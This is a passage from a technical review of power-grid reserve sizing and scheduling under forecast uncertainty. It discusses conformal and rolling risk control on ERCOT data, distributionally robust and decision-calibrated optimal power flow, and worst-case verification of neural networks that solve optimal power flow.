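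The test is weaker evidence for the adaptive updates. Recalibrating on the latest 100 days, without a working level, gave almost the same coverage and used slightly less reserve. The clear improvement came from treating the two directions separately. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues did not test a 100-day method that does this, and it might have done just as well. The adaptive method would still have the advantage of a guarantee that does not assume exchangeability.

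Pooling the hours also hid large differences between them. With one level per direction, miss rates ranged from 2.48% to 8.67% across the hours of the day. Each hour has 731 observations, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, far too little to explain a rate of 8.67%. Setting a separate level for each hour narrowed the range to between 3.71% and 5.64% but required 200 MW more reserve. ERCOT already buys reserve by the hour, so it could adopt this grouping without changing its market.

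Grouping by hour of day is convenient, but an assurance case also needs coverage by weather. The theorem applies to any group the operator can identify in advance, such as days with a forecast of severe cold, but only days in that group count toward the limit. With daily updates, the 13% limit holds after two years. If there were ten severe-cold days a year, it would take more than 70 years to reach the same limit for that group.

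### Expected uncovered deviation

All these results count misses but don't measure their size. Suppose two reserves each fall short in 5% of hours, one by 100 MW each time and the other by 2,000 MW. Both have 95% coverage in the upward direction, although the operator can probably cover the 100 MW shortfall with imports or a small overload of its plants.

Expected uncovered deviation measures the difference. It is the average of max(0, ε − R) over all hours, including those with no shortfall, where ε is the forecast error and R is the upward reserve. It equals the miss rate times the average size of a miss, so it is 0.05 × 100 = 5 MW for the first reserve and 100 MW for the second. The downward version reverses the signs.

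The measure depends on the most extreme errors, so the choice of statistical model matters. Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, calculated it for a synthetic version of the New York grid. In most zones, assuming normally distributed errors underestimated the uncovered deviation, often by a lot, because very large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts.

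Expected uncovered deviation is an average, so it gives no extra weight to a very large shortfall. The 55 MW budget in the ERCOT test amounts to about 482,000 MWh a year. An operator that was short by 10,000 MW for two whole days and had no other shortfall that year would use 480,000 MWh and stay within the budget. Customers would much prefer the same energy spread over a thousand small shortfalls. The assurance case therefore also needs to limit the largest shortfall to what the operator's emergency measures can absorb.

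### Rolling risk control

Adaptive conformal inference works only with misses. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the idea to other measures of loss and called the result rolling risk control. In the ERCOT version, the reserve is a model's estimate plus an adjustment θ in megawatts. After each day the operator compares L<sub>d</sub>, the day's average uncovered deviation, with the budget ρ:

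θ<sub>d+2</sub> = θ<sub>d+1</sub> + γ(L<sub>d</sub> − ρ).

The step size for upward reserve was 0.1, so a day with an average uncovered deviation of 555 MW would raise the reserve by 0.1 × (555 − 55) = 50 MW. A day with no uncovered deviation would lower it by 5.5 MW.

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues set budgets of 55 MW upward and 48 MW downward, based on how much need the directional method had left uncovered in 2022 and 2023. The 55 MW budget corresponds to an average miss of about 1,100 MW in the roughly 5% of hours with misses. They chose these values for the experiment and do not recommend them to operators.

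A reserve tuned once on the historical data left 73.3 MW uncovered upward and 18.9 MW downward in the test, so the upward reserve was too small and the downward reserve was larger than necessary. Rolling risk control reduced the uncovered upward amount to 56.6 MW, still slightly over budget, and used 9,027 MW of reserve on average instead of 9,536 MW. This 5.3% reduction came entirely from the downward reserve, which fell by 856 MW while the upward reserve rose by 347 MW.

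As with coverage, the pooled result was much worse at some hours than it was overall. At the worst hour of the day, the uncovered deviation was more than double its budget, exceeding it by 69.6 MW. Separate adjustments for each hour cut the largest excess to 6.3 MW and met both budgets overall. But they needed about 9,700 MW of reserve, which is 7.4% more than the pooled version and also more than the original reserve. An operator who wants reliable reserves at every hour is therefore unlikely to get the 5.3% saving.

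Rolling risk control has a similar guarantee. Over D days, the average loss exceeds the budget by at most an amount proportional to 1/D. But this guarantee requires two conditions that the guarantee for misses does not.

The first is that the researchers capped the loss at the largest error of 2022 and 2023 in each direction, so a worse error would count only up to that size. The theorem bounds the average capped loss. The true uncovered deviation could be higher, and the cap matters most in unprecedented events.

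The second condition is that some finite adjustment would keep the loss within budget on every future day, including the worst day the grid will ever have. Any limit on the adjustment must be high enough to allow this, and the reserve must be available to buy. Past data can make this assumption plausible but cannot prove it.

Even when both conditions hold, the bound may be loose. Suppose an extra 5,000 MW would always be enough, the cap is 10,000 MW and the adjustment starts at zero. After 731 days the theorem would allow an average of about 151 MW, almost three times the budget.

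Neither method shows that the reserve would work when needed. The ERCOT test treated Texas as a single point and left out power lines, plant failures and changes within the hour. Reserve behind a congested line would count in full, although the operator might not be able to use it.

### A fault in ERCOT's own reserve model

In 2026 ERCOT began using a probabilistic model of plant failures and net-load forecast errors to set two of its reserve products. For 2027 it plans to compare criteria by the amount of reserve each requires, its estimated cost and the modelled risk, according to Mago (2026) in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies*. ERCOT therefore faces a practical choice between limiting how often reserves fall short and limiting how much they fall short by.

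On 27 July 2026, ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) disclosed that the new model had been setting the requirements for both products too low. ERCOT had made errors in processing and aligning the forecast-error data, and the optimisation also had problems. As a result, the model underestimated the uncertainty in net load, and ERCOT bought less reserve than the method approved by the Texas utility commission appears to require.

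Adaptive calibration could have made up for part of this, because it reacts to misses whatever their cause. But it can count misses only if forecasts and outcomes are matched correctly, so an alignment error in the shared data could distort its corrections too. Plant failures are also too rare to give it much feedback. An operator would still need to check the software independently, for example by recalculating a few days' reserve from the raw data before the model goes into use.

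## Scheduling generation against forecast uncertainty

Robust scheduling accounts for power line limits, which the ERCOT reserve tests left out. The operator chooses a range of possible forecast errors, called an uncertainty set, and software finds the cheapest schedule that respects every limit for all errors in the set. If the set is too small, lines may overload, and if it is too large, the operator pays for reserve it rarely needs. Conformal prediction can size the set so that it contains the actual error a chosen fraction of the time. A recent alternative is to size it by counting the limit violations that the resulting schedules would have caused.

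### Robust optimisation

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that respect the physical limits of the network. The ordinary version uses a single forecast. The robust version is

minimise cost(z), subject to g(z, ξ) ≤ 0 for every ξ in U.

Here z is the schedule, ξ is the list of forecast errors and U is the uncertainty set. The function g gives the largest amount by which the schedule exceeds any limit, so a value of zero or less means no violation.

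Generators can respond once the actual wind is known, so the schedule also includes a response rule. A common choice is p(ξ) = p − Aξ, where p is the planned output, ξ is the vector of wind forecast errors, and each entry of A is the share of one wind farm's error that one generator offsets. The shares for each farm add up to 1, which keeps supply and demand in balance. The set contains infinitely many errors, but a linear limit holds for all of them if it holds for the worst one, which the software can usually calculate directly.

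Suppose two wind farms, each forecast to produce 100 MW, send their power to a city over a line with a 240 MW limit. A gas plant in the city offsets all wind errors. The operator chooses a square uncertainty set, in which each farm's error is between −20 and +20 MW. If both errors are +20 MW, the line reaches its 240 MW limit and the gas plant lowers its output by 40 MW. If both are −20 MW, the plant raises its output by 40 MW. The operator therefore buys 40 MW of reserve in each direction, and no error in the set can break a limit.

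Suppose the first farm produces 30 MW more than forecast and the second 10 MW less. This outcome is outside the set, but the total error is only +20 MW. The line carries 220 MW, the gas plant lowers its output by 20 MW, and no constraint is violated.

Such outcomes can be common. If the two errors are independent and equally likely to take any value from −25 to +25 MW, the set has 64% coverage. But a violation requires a total error of more than 40 MW in either direction, which happens 4% of the time. To get 96% coverage, the operator would have to widen the set to about ±24.5 MW. The worst case would then put 249 MW on the line, so the gas plant could no longer handle the errors alone.

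Coverage is a safe but sometimes expensive target. If an uncertainty set has 95% coverage and the schedule is feasible for every outcome in it, the schedule stays within its limits at least 95% of the time, and possibly much more often.

### Protection against a range of distributions

A robust schedule gives no guarantee for errors outside the set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead requires the schedule to keep the probability of a violation below a limit, such as 5%, under a range of error distributions. The range includes every distribution within a stated distance of the one that gives each past error the same probability. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend worst-case tests of this kind for autonomous systems in general, because rare conditions can cause most of the harm.

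The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. For distributions Q<sub>1</sub> and Q<sub>2</sub>,

W(Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub>) = inf<sub>Π</sub> ∫ ‖ξ<sub>1</sub> − ξ<sub>2</sub>‖ dΠ(ξ<sub>1</sub>, ξ<sub>2</sub>),

where Π ranges over all the ways of moving the probability from Q<sub>1</sub> to Q<sub>2</sub>.

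The radius r is the largest distance the operator allows for. A radius of 100 MW allows every error to grow by 100 MW, or 1% of the probability to move by 10,000 MW. The second case resembles PJM's errors of about 9,000 MW during Winter Storm Elliott.

*Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) applies a formula for the margin this takes. The formula uses the distance from each past forecast error to the nearest error that would violate an operating limit. The schedule keeps the probability of a violation to at most 5% throughout a radius r if the 5% of past errors closest to a violation are, on average, at least r/0.05 away from one. For a radius of 100 MW, that distance is 2,000 MW. Lowering the allowed probability to 1% would require an average of 10,000 MW, but only over the closest 1% of past errors.

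If the true distribution is further away than the radius, the 5% limit no longer applies, although the schedule may still work. By the same formula, the worst-case violation rate grows at most in proportion to the distance. The limit is 10% at twice the radius and 100% at 20 times, where it no longer guarantees anything.

So the guarantee depends on choosing a large enough radius. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) sets the radius just large enough for the ambiguity set to include the true distribution with a chosen probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lets a model predict the radius, and proves that the promised limit on average cost holds at least as often as the predicted radius is large enough. Past data can show how far a limited sample is likely to be from the distribution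 that produced it, but not how much the grid will change by next year. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) suggests choosing the radius by backtesting, which has the same weakness, and notes that a larger radius lowers expected profit.

### A test with higher demand than in training

*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) tested DRO on a simulated grid with three power plants. Two of the plants can together meet demand of up to 0.75 units, and the third, which is expensive, has to run when demand is higher. A linear rule determines which plants to switch on, based on the day-ahead demand forecast.

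The researchers trained the rule in three ways. Imitation training copies the best decisions for past days. Prescriptive training minimises cost directly and requires the rule to meet demand on every training day. The DRO version also protects against forecast distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the training data. All three used 30 simulated days on which demand rarely exceeded 0.75 units. The tests used 30 similar days and 30 days with higher demand. At 18:00, the Wasserstein distance from the training forecasts was 0.017 units for the similar days and 0.185 units for the higher-demand days. Total cost includes a penalty of $1,000 per unit-hour of unmet demand.

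| Training | Total cost, similar days | Unmet demand, similar days | Total cost, high-demand days | Unmet demand, high-demand days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $5,093 | 0.28 | $11,023 | 4.85 |
| Prescriptive | $5,683 | 0.01 | $9,201 | 1.99 |
| DRO | $6,709 | 0 | $8,726 | 0.59 |

On the high-demand days, DRO cut unmet demand by 88% compared with imitation and by 70% compared with prescriptive training. But on similar days, DRO cost 18% more than prescriptive training for almost no benefit.

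Whether DRO is worthwhile depends on how often demand shifts and how much an outage costs. DRO cost $1,026 more than prescriptive training on the similar days and saved $475 on the high-demand days. It would therefore pay off only if more than about two-thirds of days had high demand, or more than about 7% if the penalty were ten times larger.

Pourahmadi and colleagues do not report the radius they used for the grid test. In their second test, on staff scheduling, the radius was 0.011 and the shift was 0.376, about 34 times as large. The DRO model, which allowed a violation rate of 30%, therefore had no guarantee on the shifted data. It still cut total cost by 52% compared with prescriptive training, but left an average of 10.5 staff positions unfilled per schedule. The researchers also chose the candidate radii as fractions of the distance to the shifted test data, which an operator would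 not know in advance.

### Choosing the size of the set by counting violations

In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) use robust scheduling with a single uncertainty set, which they build in two steps.

The first step learns its location and shape. One neural network predicts the output of each wind farm, f(x), from recent output and a weather-based forecast. Another predicts a matrix L(x), which describes how large the errors are likely to be and how errors at different farms are related. The score of an outcome y is

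s = ‖L(x)<sup>−1</sup>(y − f(x))‖,

and the set contains every physically possible outcome with a score of at most λ. With the ordinary measure of length, the set is an ellipse for two farms and an ellipsoid for more. Other measures give sets with flat sides. A square set includes the case where both farms have their largest error at once, whereas an ellipse can leave out that corner if the data show it is unlikely. In the two-farm example, a circle with a radius of 20 MW would need only 28 MW of reserve in each direction instead of 40. The researchers train both networks to assign high probability to past outcomes, without considering the schedule.

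The second step chooses the size, λ, using data kept out of training. For each of 40 candidate sizes and each past case, the software calculates a schedule, applies the actual wind, and records whether the schedule violated any reserve or line limit. It then selects the smallest size with few enough violations.

What counts as few enough comes from conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses with a known maximum. If V of the n calibration cases have violations and the acceptable rate is ε, the rule is

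(V + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,500 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the operator can accept up to 74 violations.

To see why this works, suppose the operator already knew tomorrow's case and chose the smallest set size with violations in at most 5% of all 1,501 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, tomorrow's is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of a violation at that size is at most 5%. Because the operator doesn't know tomorrow's case, the rule counts it as a violation, which can only lead to the same size or a larger one. If a larger set never causes more violations, the 5% limit still holds.

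### How a larger set can cause more violations

That last condition always holds for coverage, because an outcome inside a set is also inside every larger one. But it can fail for schedules, because the software also changes the schedule when the set grows.

A second version of the earlier example adds a small plant on the same side of the line as the wind farms. This plant normally supplies a nearby town, and its reserve costs more than the city plant's. With a set of ±20 MW, the city plant still offsets all errors. With a set of ±25 MW it cannot, because errors of +25 MW at both farms would put 250 MW on the line. The town plant has to absorb 10 MW of the extra wind power. In one of the cheapest schedules, it offsets 40% of the second farm's error and holds 10 MW of reserve in each direction.

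Suppose the first farm then produces 30 MW more than forecast and the second 30 MW less. The errors cancel, so under the ±20 MW schedule no plant has to change its output. Under the ±25 MW schedule, the town plant must raise its output by 12 MW but has only 10 MW of reserve. The ±30 MW schedule has no violation because the outcome is inside the set.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when losses rise and fall in this way, the rule can produce an average loss almost as high as the maximum. It also describes the fix that Stratigakos and colleagues use, called the upper envelope. A case counts as a violation at a given size if it causes a violation at that size or any larger candidate size. If 0 means no violation and 1 means a violation, the example's record for the three sizes changes from 0, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 0. The corrected count never rises as the set grows, so the proof applies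 to it. Actual violations cannot exceed the corrected count, so the limit applies to them too.

The correction can make the chosen set larger than necessary, but not larger than coverage would require. An outcome inside the set at one size is also inside it at every larger size, so it never counts as a violation. Every violation counted under the correction is therefore also a miss, meaning an outcome outside the set.

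Other guarantees don't need the envelope, but they are looser. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds how far the average loss can exceed the target when the user chooses among a fixed list of sizes. For 1,500 independent cases and 40 sizes, the bound is about 6 percentage points, which is more than the 5% limit itself. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

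### Violations and costs on two test grids

Stratigakos and colleagues scheduled energy and reserve 15 minutes ahead on two simulated grids. One has five buses (the points where lines and plants connect) and two wind farms. The other, RTS-GMLC, is a standard test system with 73 buses, 120 lines and, in this version, four wind farms. They used about 5,000 cases for training, 1,500 for calibration and 4,400 for testing, and set reliability targets from 70% to 95%.

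The 5-bus tests also included end-to-end training, which adjusts the set's shape and size together to reduce operating cost plus a penalty for violations. The table gives results for the 95% target, which allows a violation rate of up to 5%.

| Grid and shape of set | How the size was chosen | Violations | Coverage | Cost per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus, ellipse | Violations | 4.5% | 92.4% | $165.12 |
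| 5-bus, ellipse | Coverage | 2.4% | 95.6% | $166.83 |
| 5-bus, ellipse | End-to-end | 0.4% | 98.8% | $173.14 |
| 5-bus, box | End-to-end | 0.3% | 99.3% | $174.85 |
| RTS-GMLC, ellipsoid | Violations | 5.6% | 88.9% | $44,810 |
| RTS-GMLC, ellipsoid | Coverage | 4.1% | 95.7% | $47,910 |
| RTS-GMLC, flat-sided | Violations | 3.8% | 88.8% | $45,350 |
| RTS-GMLC, flat-sided | Coverage | 1.5% | 95.2% | $47,940 |

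Averaged over all shapes and targets, costs were about 0.7% higher on the 5-bus grid and 5% higher on RTS-GMLC when the set was calibrated to coverage rather than to violations. How closely the target was met depended more on the calibration method than on whether the set's shape adapted to current conditions.

Most of the saving comes from accepting more violations. For a given trained model, both methods choose from the same range of schedules, and calibrating to violations usually picks a smaller set. An operator could get similar schedules by lowering the coverage target, but would have to guess how far to lower it. The benefit of the new method is that the operator gets roughly the reliability it asked for. An operator used to the extra margin from coverage may not want to give it up.

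End-to-end training did worse even after allowing for its lower violation rate. With a 70% target, the end-to-end ellipse cost $166.58 and had violations in 5.6% of cases, while the violation-calibrated ellipse with a 95% target cost $165.12 and had violations in 4.5%. These results come from one implementation on a very small grid, so they are weak evidence against end-to-end training in general.

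The upper envelope made little difference on the 5-bus grid, where it changed the chosen size in one of 24 comparisons. On RTS-GMLC it led to a larger set in 20 of 24. For one shape, a slanted box, the set calibrated to coverage was larger than the one calibrated to violations, cost 9% more and had slightly more violations (2.9% against 2.6%, or about 15 test cases). For some of the largest sets, no schedule could meet every limit, so the software had to relax a few, which may explain part of the difference in violations.

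### What the violation guarantee leaves out

The ellipsoid on RTS-GMLC missed its 95% target, with violations in 5.6% of cases instead of at most 5%, and narrowly missed its 90% target. If the 4,400 test cases were independent, the violation rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and more if violations occur in clusters. The misses could therefore be due to chance, but they could also mean that the calibration and test periods were not exchangeable. If the 1,500 calibration cases were consecutive quarter-hours, they would cover only about 16 days. Stratigakos and colleagues recommend recalibrating periodically, which would help with gradual changes but not with abrupt ones such as the first storm of the winter.

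A 5% limit is also loose for a power grid, since it would allow violations in about 438 hours a year. At a 99% target, 1,500 calibration cases would allow only 14 violations, and a single windy day could produce all of them. Like coverage, the violation count does not reflect how large the violations are or when they occur.

A bigger concern is that the violations are simulated. The tests used a DC approximation of the network, which treats power flows as linear and ignores voltage limits and losses. The software used this approximation both to make and to check the schedules, so the tests could not reveal errors in the approximation. The tests also treated demand as known and did not require the grid to survive the loss of a line or generator, as the N-1 criterion does.

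An operator could count violations with a more accurate AC model, or with measurements from the real grid. The schedules would still come from the simpler DC model, but calibration could make up for some of its errors. However, the proof requires that the schedule for the largest candidate set cause no violations. In the DC model this holds if a feasible schedule exists, because the set includes every possible wind output. With an AC check, even that schedule might violate a voltage limit, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

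Zhang and Chen use the full AC equations and also require the grid to remain stable after small disturbances. But their guarantee applies only to the grid model they specify, and recalibrating on more wind data would not fix an error in that model. The version they work out assumes lines without losses and loads that draw constant power, and they note that applying the result to a more detailed model would require a separate proof.

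### Using one forecast for several decisions

A set calibrated to one schedule can be misleading for other uses. On RTS-GMLC, the ellipsoid with a 90% reliability target contained the actual wind output only 79% of the time, and the one with a 70% target contained it 49% of the time. This is acceptable for the schedule because many of the misses do it no harm. But anyone who mistook the first ellipsoid for a 90% prediction set and used it to decide how much gas to order would be taking about twice the intended risk of a miss.

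Tuning a forecast to a decision can also make its intervals too wide. In *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning and Risk-Triggered Re-Optimization for Two-Stage Robust Microgrid Operation* (2026), the nominal 90% intervals of a load forecast trained for microgrid operation had 99% coverage on an extreme day. The paper's justification is that intervals that are too narrow would harm the schedule more. Someone using the same forecast to price a contract might prefer intervals with the stated coverage.

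Even for the original decision, the calibration applies only to the network and prices used to produce it. If a line is out for maintenance or gas becomes more expensive, the software will choose different schedules, and the old violation counts may no longer apply. Recounting them takes up to 60,000 schedule calculations (40 sizes for each of 1,500 cases), though these can run in parallel.

The two-step method limits the problem because only the size of the set depends on the schedule. An operator can train one model and keep several sizes, one calibrated to coverage for general use and others for particular decisions. Stratigakos and colleagues suggest something similar for schedules in which some limits must be more reliable than others, such as line limits compared with reserve limits. The operator calibrates a size for each group of limits and uses the largest. Since the corrected count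 never rises with size, the guarantee applies to every group, but the whole schedule becomes as conservative as the strictest group requires. End-to-end training is less flexible because the shape of the set also depends on the decision, so a new use may require retraining.

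## Proving limits on neural networks that solve optimal power flow

Calibrating an uncertainty set by counting violations can take 60,000 schedule calculations, and operators also need large batches of schedules to simulate the risks of the coming day. A neural network that imitates an optimal power flow solver can produce these schedules thousands of times faster, but its schedule for an untested input may overload a line. Verification tools search a whole range of inputs and prove a limit on the worst overload. Researchers have done this for simplified models of large grids and, in 2025, for the full AC equations on a grid with 793 buses. Most of the limits they proved for the larger AC grids are still too loose for operators to rely on.

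### Why a low average error is not enough

The full AC equations are nonlinear, and a conventional solver has to start again for every new pattern of demand. Operators who are short of time often use the DC approximation instead (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026, *ML-OPF-Bench*). With a learned substitute, engineers do most of the work in advance by solving thousands of cases and training a network to predict each generator's output from the demand at every bus. A new case then takes milliseconds or less. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) describes a cautious way to use this speed, in which the network screens a very large number of operating points and engineers study the few critical ones with conventional tools.

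Training usually rewards a small average error, but that does not rule out an overload, because the cheapest schedule often loads a line to its limit. Suppose a plant should produce 300 MW, with 60 MW serving a nearby town and 240 MW leaving over a line with a 240 MW limit. If the neural network sets the plant 1% too high, at 303 MW, the line carries 243 MW.

Breaking a limit can make a schedule look cheaper. Liu and colleagues compared learned methods on several test grids. On a 300-bus grid with the DC approximation, plain linear regression produced schedules that cost 0.003% less than the true optimum on average but violated network limits. *LUMINA* (2026), another benchmark, measures violations, but its main feasibility score averages them over the test cases, so one severe overload would barely change it.

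Results also depend heavily on the test conditions. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the best-ranked AC method had an average error of 0.306% in generator output on a 118-bus grid. The error rose to 87% under heavy load and congestion.

### Searching for the worst case

A verification problem has an input range, a property and a search. The range might be every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and the property might be that no line exceeds its limit by more than 10 MW. If f(x) is the network's schedule for demand x, and v is the largest overload this schedule causes, the search looks for

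ν* = max v(x, f(x)) over every x in the range.

The property holds if ν* is at most 10 MW. Testing can only show that ν* is at least as large as the worst overload found so far. A verifier also calculates an upper bound on ν*, and this bound is a valid guarantee even when it exceeds ν*.

Most of the networks in this research consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A very small network shows how the search works:

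y = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The difference x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, which gives an upper bound of 2 for y. But the true maximum is 1, because the two differences have opposite signs and at least one unit always outputs zero. The bound is too high because the method treats the units as independent. In a network with several layers, the gap between the computed bounds and the true range tends to grow from layer to layer.

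Splitting the range into two cases closes the gap. If x<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as x<sub>2</sub>, the second unit outputs zero and y = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 1. If x<sub>2</sub> is larger, the first unit outputs zero and y is again at most 1. The inputs (1, 0) produce 1, so this bound cannot be improved.

Suppose y is an overload and the operator can tolerate 1.5. The interval bound of 2 is too loose to show that the network stays within that limit, but the split proves that it does. If the operator can tolerate only 0.8, the inputs (1, 0) are a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

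Branch and bound repeats this splitting systematically. The software keeps an upper bound for each part of the range, along with the worst violation it has found. It discards parts whose upper bound is acceptable and splits the others. This will eventually settle the question, but it can take a very long time. A network with 150 ReLU units has up to 2<sup>150</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, and the method is practical only because good bounds eliminate most of them early.

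### Encoding a ReLU unit with a binary variable

Engineers can also hand the whole search to a general-purpose optimisation solver. For a unit with input z between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive, they introduce a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. The output a must satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U × b, and a ≤ z − L × (1 − b).

When b = 0, the first and third conditions force a to be zero, and the second then limits the input z to zero or less. When b = 1, the second and fourth conditions force a to equal z, and the first limits z to zero or more. The four conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. Line flows in the DC approximation are linear in generation and demand, so the search becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist.

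The solver gets quick approximate bounds by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. In the small network, L = −1 and U = 1, and the conditions then allow a to be as large as (z + 1)/2. For the two units together,

(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 + (x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> + 1)/2 = 1.

This linear bound gives the true maximum without splitting because the inputs cancel. Deeper networks usually still need splits, but fewer than with interval bounds.

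The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines, and it can process many parts of the range at once on a graphics processor (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). It came first in the field's 2026 competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

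### The first guarantees

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) produced the first worst-case guarantees for neural networks that solve DC optimal power flow. They let each load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum and solved 100,000 random cases for each of seven test grids. They trained networks on 80,000 of these, then used the mixed-integer encoding to find the worst violation anywhere in the load range. The table shows results for the five largest grids, each averaged over five networks.

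| Grid | Average error in generator output | Average line overload in the test set | Worst overload in 100,000 cases | Worst overload in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 0.07% | 1.0 MW | 37 MW | 120 MW |
| 57 buses | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 0.31% | 1.4 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 162 buses | 0.61% | 2.1 MW | 180 MW | 974 MW |
| 300 buses | 0.90% | 96 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the search found an overload 33 times larger than any in 100,000 cases, equal to 12% of the grid's maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, it found that no demand in the range would lead the networks to overload a line.

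Many of the worst overloads have a common cause. The network predicts the output of every generator except one, which makes up any remaining difference between supply and demand. Small errors in the predictions for many generators can therefore add up at that one. In 24 of the 35 networks, the worst overload was on a line directly connected to it.

The worst cases also occurred at the edges of the input range, so an operator may be able to reduce the worst-case figures by training the network on a wide range and using it only on a narrower one. On three of the grids, narrowing the range from 60–100% to 68–92% of maximum load cut all these figures by more than four-fifths. But the narrower range excludes the days of highest demand, unless the operator can extend the training range well above that demand.

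To save time, Venzke and colleagues removed the binary variable of any unit that was always active, or always inactive, in all 100,000 cases, which was more than half the units. This weakens the guarantee because a unit that never switched in the data might still switch at an untested input. The encoding would then misrepresent the network there, and the worst-case figures could be too low. Removing a variable is safe only when the bounds prove that the unit cannot switch.

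### From DC to AC

Later work extended the DC results to larger grids. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) checks all limits in one run by adding layers that select the largest violation. ReLU units can compute a maximum because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) combines a general neural network verifier with techniques that speed up the search. It too found worst cases that were often orders of magnitude worse than the average.

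*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) searches for the schedule that most exceeds the optimal cost, instead of the worst overload, using DC power flow models of grids with up to 1,354 buses. Neural networks whose schedules cost less than 1% above the optimum on average could produce schedules costing more than twice the optimum in the worst case.

Verification is much harder with the AC equations because they multiply voltages by one another, so the problem is no longer linear. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a grid with only 39 buses, which the solver could not finish in five hours.

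Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) made the problem more manageable in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* by changing what the network predicts. A "power network" predicts generators' output and voltages, and a conventional power flow calculation then works out the rest of the grid. The verifier cannot trace bounds through that calculation, which works by repeated approximation, so it cannot prove anything about the lines. A "voltage network" instead predicts the voltage at every bus. Line currents and generator output follow from these voltages by direct formulas, so the verifier can check all the limits.

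The researchers also used verification during training. Besides the usual penalties for errors, they penalised the upper bound on each worst-case violation, calculated with fast linear bounds. They added the penalties for voltages and line currents after 50 of the 1,000 training rounds and those for generators after 300, because tightening the voltage and current bounds also tightens the generator bounds. Halfway through training, they set half the network's weights to zero.

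After training, they used α,β-CROWN to bound the worst case. Each run gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether a violation can exceed 100 MW, so they reran it with different thresholds until the bound was precise enough or time ran out.

### AC results up to 793 buses

The table shows the proven upper limits on violations by the voltage networks, first with ordinary training, then with verification added to training. Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Power is in units of 100 MW, or 100 megavars for reactive power, which supports voltage. Voltage is relative to its nominal value.

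| Grid | Generator output | Reactive output | Voltage | Line current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

The "before" figures exaggerate how badly ordinary networks behave. A limit of 3,820 units is 382,000 MW, on a grid whose nominal load is 13,218 MW, but the largest generator violation in 5,000 test cases on that grid was 75 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large limits to loose bounds and a search capped at 300 seconds.

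The improvement is therefore partly that the networks are easier to analyse. In the test cases, adding verification to training hardly changed the largest generator violation on the 793-bus grid (75 to 76 MW) and raised it on the 118-bus grid (121 to 148 MW). Random tests can miss the worst inputs, so the new networks may still be safer on those inputs, but the table alone cannot show by how much.

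The clearest success is the 57-bus grid, where no demand in the range makes the voltage network predict an overloaded line. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage limit of 0.35 means a bus could be outside its permitted range by up to 35% of nominal voltage. Giraud and colleagues accept that the limit may need to fall before widespread use. They are less worried about the generator violations, because software can cut an excessive instruction back to the plant's maximum. However, another plant then has to make up the difference, which changes the flows on the lines.

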